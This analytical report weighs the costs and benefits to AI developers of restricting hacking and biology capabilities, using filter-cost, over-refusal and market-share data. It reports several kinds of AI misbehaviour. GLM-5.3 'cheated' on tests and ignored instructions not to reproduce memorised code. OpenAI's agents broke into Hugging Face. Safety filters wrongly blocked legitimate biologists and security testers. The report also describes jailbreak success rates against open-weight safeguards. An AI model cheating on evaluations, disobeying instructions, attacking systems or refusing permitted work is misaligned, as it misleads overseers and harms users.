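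In another experiment, GLM-5.3 worked for a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40. These experiments show how much time the models can save a security researcher, but they are weaker evidence of what a novice could do.

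Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3, so it has reasons to emphasise the danger. Still, its findings on capability broadly matched CAISI's, and Z.ai itself advertised the model's strength in hacking. Anthropic's choice of Mythos Preview as the comparison matters more, because that model dates from April and Anthropic had a stronger one, Mythos 5, by the time GLM-5.3 came out.

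Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen report, show GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so these scores aren't comparable with Anthropic's count of complete exploits. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. Mythos 5 also gained more from the next four hours, completing another 66 tasks while GLM-5.3 completed another 25.

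The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer attack scenarios, based partly on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route through a network, coordinate steps that depend on one another and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the tests were not identical.

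| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench (Anthropic) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Full control of a program (Anthropic) | 4% of tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Average progress on ExploitBench (Z.ai) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks in six hours (Z.ai) | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios (Irregular) | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

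Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That was eight months before GLM-5.3, which suggests the lag in multi-stage attacks may be longer than CAISI's four months. AISI also found a longer lag for GLM-5.2 on the network simulation than on the short tasks, and the model did best on short technical tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Open-weight models seem to catch up sooner in individual hacking skills than in carrying out a whole attack.

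Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may also come from memory. In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Remembering the original code may help a model spot a planted change, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw that was already in the original, as most real flaws are. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

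This is a good reason to distrust scores for finding flaws in well-known software. It matters less for the 13 attack scenarios, which were a separate test. It also isn't a reason to think that GLM-5.3 is further behind than it looks, because Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too.

GLM-5.3 needs a great deal of computing power, as Tom's Hardware points out, so few people could run it at a useful speed at home. But an attacker can rent the hardware or use the smaller Flash version, whose weights Z.ai has also published.

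### Safeguards on the open-weight models

The open-weight models in these tests had few safeguards that hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks but complied after AISI asked again a few times. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without objection.

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, but it did refuse an openly malicious request from Anthropic. The wording probably explains the difference, since a task in a security test doesn't have to look like a crime. Fasano and colleagues then used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

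The 100% figure is for a copy of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic had modified. Nobody outside Anthropic can modify Claude in this way, so the comparison is a fair guide to what an attacker would face, but not to how well each company trained its model to refuse.

Some developers do better than others at training refusals. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 seemed potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had tested. Stronger refusals could protect the public from people who use the model through a website and give up easily. They do much less against someone who downloads the weights, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards cheaply and with little loss of capability.

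### Restrictions at closed rivals

Anthropic's lead over other closed developers in April was very short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI ranked GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested for hacking. It was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

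But these closed rivals restrict their models in similar ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reserve their models' full hacking capabilities for vetted users. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, is Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards.

The companies differ in how much they allow each type of customer. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI made its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and that the model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. A legitimate security firm that finds Anthropic's limits too tight might therefore get what it needs from OpenAI. An attacker would have to pass vetting at either company or jailbreak the public version.

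Closed rivals are therefore an alternative mainly for legitimate customers, who may switch over a difference in filters or approval rules, while the open-weight models are also an option for attackers.

### Biology

There is much less public evidence on biology. Testers can let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't let it make a pathogen, so they mostly rely on questions, written plans and laboratory troubleshooting. AISI reported in December 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at all three, but that finding was about frontier models in general. AISI's study of open-weight models covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other capabilities.

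CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do, but this doesn't show whether GLM-5.2's answers would help anyone make a weapon.

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their biology safeguards in mid-2025, with Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. By June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as a closed model from December 2025, so it has probably passed the level of general capability at which those two companies became worried about biology. If knowledge of biology rises with general capability, open-weight models may already be about as helpful in biology as Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.

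But it may not rise at the same rate. A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, or put most of its effort into coding, as Z.ai says it did with GLM-5.3. The 2025 safeguards were also precautions, so a model that matched those two systems wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. It seems more likely than not that open-weight models have caught up with the closed models of mid-2025 in biology. But this is a guess from general scores, whereas the evidence on hacking is far stronger.

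### How long a restricting developer is alone

Open-weight models took between four and five months to catch up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, and by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which did about as well on Anthropic's own tests. Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra can do more than GLM-5.3, and restricting those further capabilities still makes a difference because no open-weight model had matched them in these tests.

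The lag is longer for complete, multi-stage attacks on networks, perhaps eight months or more. If the shorter lag of four to seven months held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight model would match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the dates would be March to June 2027. These are rough projections from a few models, most of them made by one company.

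DeepSeek's December risk policy might slow things down a little, but its strictest rule covers only models at the global frontier, so it never applies to a developer that stays four months behind. The rule one level down would apply sooner, but it still lets DeepSeek publish the weights.

These periods measure how long an open-weight model takes to become as good as the restricted one. A user whose request is blocked doesn't need to wait that long, because a weaker model that answers is more useful to them if it is good enough for the job. Open-weight models were already good enough for simple hacking tasks before GLM-5.3. On the hardest tasks, the developer that restricts its model leads open-weight models by some months, as does any closed rival that restricts the same capability.

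## What does a restriction cost and save the developer, apart from customers?

A developer that restricts a capability before its rivals do pays for the safeguards itself. In the invented example of two developers, that cost was 1.2, with no breakdown. Part of it is computing power, and the rest comes from refusing harmless requests, giving weaker answers, vetting customers and holding models back. Anthropic has published figures for some of these costs, all measured on its own systems.

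### Computing power

Filters are AI models too, so they cost money to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported that an early version of Anthropic's filters added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. With the filters, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without them.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a design that needs much less compute. The system first runs a probe, which adds almost no compute because it is a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while it writes an answer. If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which takes more compute and reads the question and answer together. The system then averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the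 probe's. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system sent only about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three others, all built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious weakness here means an attack that got detailed answers to most of the test questions.

| Filter design | Running cost (older design = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
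|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.036% | 9 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

Assuming the older design added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the newest adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost at roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4, which would add $10 million to a $1 billion bill. The percentage would be higher for a small, cheap model, because the separate classifier costs about the same whichever model it is used with.

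Building the filters is a separate expense. The paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. This kind of expense doesn't grow much with the number of users, so it burdens a small developer more than a large one.

### Refusing harmless requests

Sharma and colleagues found that their filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true increase could have been noticeably higher or lower. The newest design refuses 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, which is correct relative to 0.38%, but the drop is about a third relative to the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design.

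Either way, the average is very low, but it includes everyone who wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. These people almost never ask anything that resembles a request for a weapon. A biologist or a penetration tester (someone whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses) may do so all day. The rate that such a group experiences is

*overall false-refusal rate × share of false refusals that fall on the group ÷ the group's share of all requests.*

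Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 0.5% of all requests, and security professionals make 2% of requests but receive all the false refusals. The filter then wrongly refuses 25% of their requests (0.5% ÷ 2%), although the developer can truthfully report an average of 0.5%. If security professionals received only half of the false refusals, 12.5% of their requests would still be wrongly refused. Even with an average of 0.05%, a group that made 0.2% of requests and received all the false refusals would have 25% of its requests wrongly refused.

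The cheaper design may add to this problem. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

Claude Fable 5 is a real case. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Yet Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, so for a biologist the rate was close to 100%. (The 5% isn't comparable with the 0.05% above. A session can contain many requests, and Fable 5's filters covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model.)

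In August, Anthropic retrained the biology filter and cut the number of biology requests it diverted by about 85%. People who ask about symptoms or lab results benefited most. The change did little for the researchers who had the most trouble with the filter. It still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

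Anthropic also loosened its restrictions on hacking in September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version, it promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Some of the reduction came from a new policy that let the public use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The filters still diverted requests to do penetration testing, write exploits or scan compiled programs for flaws.

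### Weaker answers

Fable 5 and 5.1 normally route suspicious requests to another model instead of refusing them, and Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much performance users lose as a result. Mythos 5.1 is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with an older Claude model handling the cybersecurity tasks that Fable's filters diverted. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they prevent the public version from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it otherwise could.

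That loss is modest, since Fable 5.1 still beat the previous version by almost 14 points. But this was a general coding test, and the loss would presumably be much larger on a test made up of exploits.

A false alarm can also affect more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for two slightly weaker models with similar filters, explains that once the filter moves a conversation to a weaker model, it stays there until the user switches back. A file or web page that the model reads can trigger the filter even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

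Anthropic passes some of the expense to the customer. It charges the weaker model's price for the replacement answer and gives a credit for processing the conversation again. A request blocked before the model has written anything is free if the cybersecurity filter blocked it, but the customer pays if the biology filter did. Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false alarms are rarest in the categories where it charges.

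Routing is a gentle alternative only if users know about it. At first, Fable 5 gave worse answers to some questions about AI development without notifying users. Anthropic made the safeguard visible after researchers objected. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff," and added that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

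### Vetting and monitoring

Vetted access is supposed to help the professionals whom the filters block, but it is slow to set up. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic said it would give some biomedical researchers access without the biology filters in the coming weeks. In August, it had only just enrolled its first participants, and other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use weaker models. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government before letting in more.

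During each month of waiting, Anthropic can't sell its best model to people with a legitimate use for it. It also has to employ people to design the programmes, check applicants and deal with officials. Anthropic didn't give the number or cost of these staff in its announcements of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Monitoring has its own drawbacks. To detect attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep all their data from Fable 5 for 30 days. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reports that companies balked, particularly those with sensitive data. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer also does any human review, so the system solves the privacy problem partly by shifting some of the work to customers.

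### Holding a model back

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public less than three months after the limited release of Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better, more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months more. Instead, it blocked nearly all of biology and started selling the model for everything else. Delay and false refusals are therefore partly substitutes, and until its filters improve, a developer that wants less of one has to accept more of the other.

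A developer that holds back a new model loses less profit than the model would have earned, because customers keep paying for its older models in the meantime. Suppose a new model would bring in $400 million of profit a month, including $250 million from customers who would otherwise use the company's existing models. Holding it back for two months would then cost the company $300 million rather than $800 million.

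A chip shortage reduces the loss further, since the developer can use those chips to serve other models. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks and then remove it until it had enough capacity, so it probably couldn't have served everyone in April either. But delay costs more when rivals are close behind, because the developer loses months in which its model would have been the best on the market. Anthropic didn't state in its launch announcements how much revenue it gave up.

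### Savings with some evidence behind them

A developer can sell restricted access as a product. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Fable 5, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analyst firm's guide for corporate buyers, still ranked it as the most expensive major model in June. Its high price may have reflected its running costs or novelty rather than a premium for vetted access, since Anthropic charged the same for Mythos 5, which was also limited to vetted users, as for the public Fable 5.

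A better example is Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. It runs on Mythos 5.1, and every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it, whether or not they have been vetted. Anthropic in effect sells the defensive results of a capability without selling direct access to it. The announcement doesn't include how much this earns.

Some restrictions also protect the developer's lead. Anthropic's filters block distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. Anthropic presents this as a safety measure, because the copy might have no safeguards, but it would want to stop rivals copying its product even if the copies were safe.

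Poor safeguards can lead to a product being pulled from the market. On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended it to comply with a US export control directive. According to HLTH (2026), a health-industry site, the concerns behind the directive arose from an Amazon research report on ways to bypass the model's safeguards, and Anthropic deployed an improved classifier before Fable 5 returned. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. A stronger filter at launch might have prevented the loss of 18 days of sales. But Fable 5 was already heavily restricted, so the episode doesn't show that restricting a model prevents regulators from intervening.

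Being ready for regulation already saves a developer some compliance work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a single compliance framework that covers both California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. A company that already tests its models and runs safeguards can reuse that work when such duties take effect, while a rival that hasn't done it has to start from nothing. Nobody seems to have estimated what this head start is worth, and it is worth nothing if the expected laws never arrive.

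Anthropic's jailbreak tests are good evidence that its filters let fewer attacks through, but they don't measure how many real crimes the filters prevented or what those crimes would have cost Anthropic. Attackers who give up leave little trace, and most of the harm would have fallen on people outside the company.

### Liability and reputation

The legal savings are more speculative. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers a developer that recognises a risk, adopts safeguards and later weakens them because a competitor's are weaker. If someone is then hurt, the developer can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had foreseen the harm and adopted safeguards against it.

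The developer might instead argue that the harm would have happened anyway, since the attacker could have used the competitor's model. GovAI answers with an analogy to asbestos. A worker develops cancer after working at five mines, none of which protected him, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's conduct. Every mine would escape liability under that test, because the worker would have fallen ill from his exposure at the other four. Some jurisdictions therefore drop the test in such cases and hold each mine liable.

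The analogy works best when several models contributed to one person's injury, which is how Williams and colleagues use it. It is weaker if the attacker used one model but could have used another, because all five mines actually exposed the worker. The brief also says it isn't a full legal analysis. The saving is therefore plausible, but developers can't yet count on it.

The foreseeability argument gives a developer much more reason to keep an existing restriction than to adopt a new one, because a company that never admits a danger hasn't created the record that would be used against it in court. Lawyers might advise such a company to keep quiet, although public concessions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably make it harder for any developer to plead ignorance.

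Williams and colleagues argue that high safety standards may also help a company recruit staff and partners, influence future regulation, and limit the damage to its reputation after an accident. They don't measure these effects.

### Which costs fall over time

The computing overhead of filtering has fallen fastest, from almost 24% to around 1% in a year, and is now too small to be a serious reason not to filter. False refusals of ordinary questions are also falling as developers retrain their classifiers on examples of harmless requests.

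Routing also becomes less of a drawback as the replacement model improves. Fable 5 sent biology requests to Claude Opus 4.8 in June and to the stronger Opus 5 by August. But the replacement has to lack the dangerous capability, so it will remain weaker in the area the user asked about.

Better classifiers can't do much for professionals whose legitimate work looks the same as an attacker's. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Even a filter that recognises such requests perfectly can't determine which ones to allow, because that depends on who is asking. The developer then has to vet applicants, which takes staff time for each one.

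Filters also start to block more harmless requests again as models become more capable. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its filter for weapons questions refused only one request in 2,000. Five months later, it was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of questions was enough, so it blocked most of biology. Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, so its filters have a deliberately wide safety margin around that subject. The restrictions are spreading to Anthropic's less capable models. Opus 5 answers biology questions without routing them elsewhere, but its successor, Opus 5.5, has filters similar to Fable 5's.

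## Do customers leave a developer that restricts its model?

In the two-developer example, a developer would lose out by restricting alone if customers worth more than 0.8 would leave for its rival. The closest thing to a real test is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with filters covering most of biology and much of hacking. Users complained loudly and some took work elsewhere, but Anthropic's revenue kept growing. Few customers seem to have left because of the filters alone, although nobody has measured this directly and a loss of a few percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

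### Four ways to respond

A customer whose request triggers a filter can move all its business to a rival, or keep its account and send only the blocked tasks elsewhere. It can also apply for vetted access, if the developer offers it, or accept the refusal or weaker answer.

These responses cost the developer very different amounts. Suppose a customer spends $100,000 a year on a model, spread evenly over its requests, and 5% of them are blocked. If the customer leaves, the developer loses $100,000 in revenue. If it moves only the blocked tasks, the developer loses $5,000. If it stays and the developer routes those tasks to a model at half the price, the developer loses $2,500. (Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as its substitute, Claude Opus, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.) If the developer vets the customer and gives it access for those tasks, it recovers the full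 $5,000, minus the cost of vetting.

So one customer that leaves does as much damage as twenty that move only their blocked tasks. Moving a few tasks is easy for a customer that already has a second supplier, and many customers have one. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied usage between January and April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets programmers reach hundreds of models through one connection. Each of the four popular apps he examined relied on a mix of models. In the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. Oren Michels, chief executive of Barndoor AI, says in Dawn that a large company might have bought from a single developer a year and a half ago, but now "no one buys only one".

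### The reaction to Fable 5

Complaints began within hours of the launch on 9 June. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026), a programmer's review, calls the safeguards much too strict and reports that a request for a security audit triggered them.

AI researchers objected most to the hidden safeguard on questions about AI development. AINews' *Anthropic Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic as expecting it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so very few customers could have lost much work to it. But a hidden safeguard can also damage trust among the many people it doesn't affect, because anyone who gets a poor answer may wonder whether the developer weakened it on purpose. This may be why Anthropic reversed its decision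 on the hidden safeguard so quickly and kept the visible filters.

In outside tests, the visible filters affected some benchmarks much more than others. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, ran Fable 5 with routing switched on, so that Claude Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused. The overall score was 75.14%. When Vals counted the refusals as failures instead, the overall score fell only to 74.92%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

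A buyer who looked only at the overall score would have seen no reason to leave, while a science company would have seen a strong reason if it had routing switched off. With routing on, the older model answered most of the blocked questions correctly. Besides softening a refusal, routing therefore keeps the customer's request, and the payment for it, with the same developer.

Customers were also slow to adopt Fable 5. The Link mailing list post *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, which reproduces an August Financial Times report, describes slower take-up than for Anthropic's earlier top models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, cites a breakdown of companies' July spending on Anthropic's models, in which Opus 4.8 had the largest share, at 28.0%. He thinks the figures support the idea that Fable 5's cost limited its adoption.

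A company that uses Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 is still Anthropic's customer. Fradkin found similar switching in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users mainly from the previous Sonnet and had no obvious effect on rival models. If customers mostly choose among one developer's models, a developer that restricts its most expensive model loses the difference in profit between that model and the one customers use instead, which is much less than the profit on the whole account.

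Some users thought the filters had spoiled the product. After its June suspension, Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter classifier, and a group called BridgeMind reran its coding tests. The debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, which the group blamed on needless routing of requests to Opus 4.8, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Nobody has verified these results. Opus 4.8 is also a strong model, so routing alone seems unlikely to explain such a large fall.

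### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the clearest case of a customer taking a blocked task elsewhere. CNA reports that the company used GLM-5.2 after leading American models declined the work. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme and was helping it use OpenAI's models to improve its defences.

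Hugging Face sent a blocked task elsewhere and then gained vetted access, without giving up American models altogether. This seems more natural for a security team than leaving. The team needs an answer that day and will use any model that gives one, but it has little reason to move the rest of its work.

The case probably makes vetted access look easier to get than it is. OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to help, and the episode was already in the news. A small security firm with the same problem would have to apply and wait. Hugging Face is also not a neutral customer, because its business depends on people sharing open models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, used the incident to argue that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions.

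A blocked task can also cost one developer money without earning its rival any. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it on their own or rented computers, so Z.ai may have earned nothing directly from the investigation, though the publicity had some value. In the two-developer example, the rival gained the full 2 that the restricting developer lost. An open-weight rival may gain much less, which weakens its commercial reason to stay unrestricted, but the restricting developer still loses the revenue.

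### Market shares

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the three developers that restrict their models, together fell from 55% of usage on OpenRouter in January 2026 to 33% in June, according to Dawn. Fable 5's filters can explain hardly any of this fall, because it was on sale for only three days of that period.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), an analysis by a Bank of Italy economist, gives the amounts underlying similar shares. The figures below cover closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

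| Week beginning | All usage on OpenRouter (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four developers (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Between January and July 2026, the four developers' share fell by almost two-thirds while their usage nearly tripled. If they had kept 62% of the market, they would have handled about 36 trillion tokens in that July week instead of 13 trillion. Much of the new traffic probably exists only because cheap models made it affordable, so the difference is not a measure of lost business. A company that has a model read a million old emails for a few dollars might never have paid a top developer's price for the same work.

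OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that they can change model with little effort, so they probably switch more readily than a bank that has built Claude into its internal systems. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps, as well as many large contracts.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for more than 70,000 American companies, tracks how many of its customers pay each developer. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the spring. In May, 41% of the companies paid Anthropic and 39% paid OpenAI, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). By July, after the launch, suspension and return of Fable 5, almost 44% paid Anthropic and almost 40% paid OpenAI. If many companies cancelled their Anthropic accounts over the filters, new customers more than replaced them.

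The index counts which companies pay, not how much, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out, so it would miss a company that kept its account but moved half its work. Measures of spending were less favourable to Anthropic. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found OpenAI growing faster among the same companies in the third quarter. On OpenRouter, Anthropic once received about three-quarters of customers' spending on the two companies' models, but by October the split was roughly even, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026). Customers shifted work and money from Anthropic to OpenAI, but OpenAI restricts its models too, so the shift is hard to interpret as a rejection of safeguards in general, though some customers may have preferred OpenAI's.

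### Revenue

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 38% in two months, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. The worst of the complaints came during this period. The most optimistic investors had hoped for more than $80 billion.

Growth then slowed from about 147% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Edition 15* of the technology analyst Nick Patience's newsletter (2026). If July's revenue was a twelfth of the annualised $65 billion, or $5.4 billion, then August and September averaged about $5.7 billion each, only 5% more. This estimate is rough, and Patience warns that annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve and that developers don't all count it in the same way.

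If the arithmetic is even roughly right, the slowdown came mostly in August and September, when Anthropic was loosening its filters on biology and hacking. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the filters were the main cause. A large company may take months to move its work, so some of the damage from June could have appeared late, but price cuts are a simpler explanation. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report, puts growth in companies' AI spending at 1.5% across August and September, down from 42% in July, after OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices by about half. According to the same summary, Anthropic attributed roughly $600 million of lost revenue growth to price cuts in its own filing.

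The filters may still have reduced Anthropic's revenue. When revenue grows by 38% in two months, nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have grown by 40% without the filters.

### Other reasons to switch

Customers had been looking for cheaper models before Fable 5 launched. A week before the launch, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that one company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Thorbecke's *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* notes that DeepSeek had made a 75% discount on its latest model permanent in May. Fable 5 launched at double the price of Opus.

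Anthropic was also short of computing power. Demand for its coding tool caused frequent outages in the spring, according to Mint. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. Willison (2026) noted on 12 July that Anthropic had originally attributed its limits on Fable 5 to a shortage of computing power, while OpenAI seemed confident that it wouldn't need to ration GPT-5.6 similarly. A programmer who moved to OpenAI that week might have left because of the filters, the cap or the price, and might not have known which mattered most.

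Some customers already distrusted Anthropic before it released Fable 5, because they feared it might compete with them. In April it had released Claude Design, which some people saw as a rival to its partner Figma's products. Several founders concluded that Anthropic might one day compete with them too, and Hindustan Times reports that they then turned in earnest to cheaper open-weight models. Fable 5 and its filters came two months after Claude Design and made the distrust worse.

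Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for Fable 5 is harder to classify. Kharazian blamed the model's disappointing adoption on this rule and the model's price. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi also lists retention among the causes of the third-quarter slowdown, along with unpopular Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, but neither writer mentions refusals.

Anthropic introduced data retention to detect misuse, so retention counts as one of the model's safeguards. On that view, Anthropic did lose business because of its safeguards, specifically because the monitoring drove buyers away. A developer that hopes to keep its customers should probably worry about how its safeguards handle their data at least as much as about false refusals.

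### The June suspension

The US government's June order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't easily sort its users by nationality, according to its statement quoted in Jetstream's *AI Advisory* (2026).

The government imposed the suspension, which is weak evidence of how customers respond to filters. A filter blocks some requests in a predictable area, while the suspension removed the whole product overnight from people who had done nothing unusual. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded an AI music company, told Dawn that the episode was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. He had found Fable 5 "game-changing", so he was reacting to losing the model rather than to how it behaved.

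Z.ai quickly took advantage by announcing that its next model would be open. It timed the launch for 5:21, apparently because Anthropic had received its order at 5:21 in the afternoon. OpenAI's closed models also looked like an unreliable alternative, since the company soon agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. But the concern seems to have faded by August, when analysts and investors ranked political uncertainty behind price and performance as a factor in customers' choice of model.

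The suspension also makes a before-and-after comparison unreliable. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and returned in July with a new classifier and a usage cap. Also in July, GPT-5.6 came out, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Anthropic launched Opus 5. A change in Anthropic's sales that month could have come from any of these events.

### How readily customers switch

Studies of price give a rough idea of how attached customers are to a model. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a model priced 10% lower had only about 0.5–0.7% more usage. On that trend, a model at half the price would have about 4% more. If customers respond this little to price, they might also put up with the occasional refusal.

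This overstates customers' loyalty, because the study compared different models with one another and did not follow customers after a price change. Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, so the trend could be flat even if customers care a great deal about price. Fradkin makes the general point that measuring how demand responds to price requires observing how use of a single model changes when its price does.

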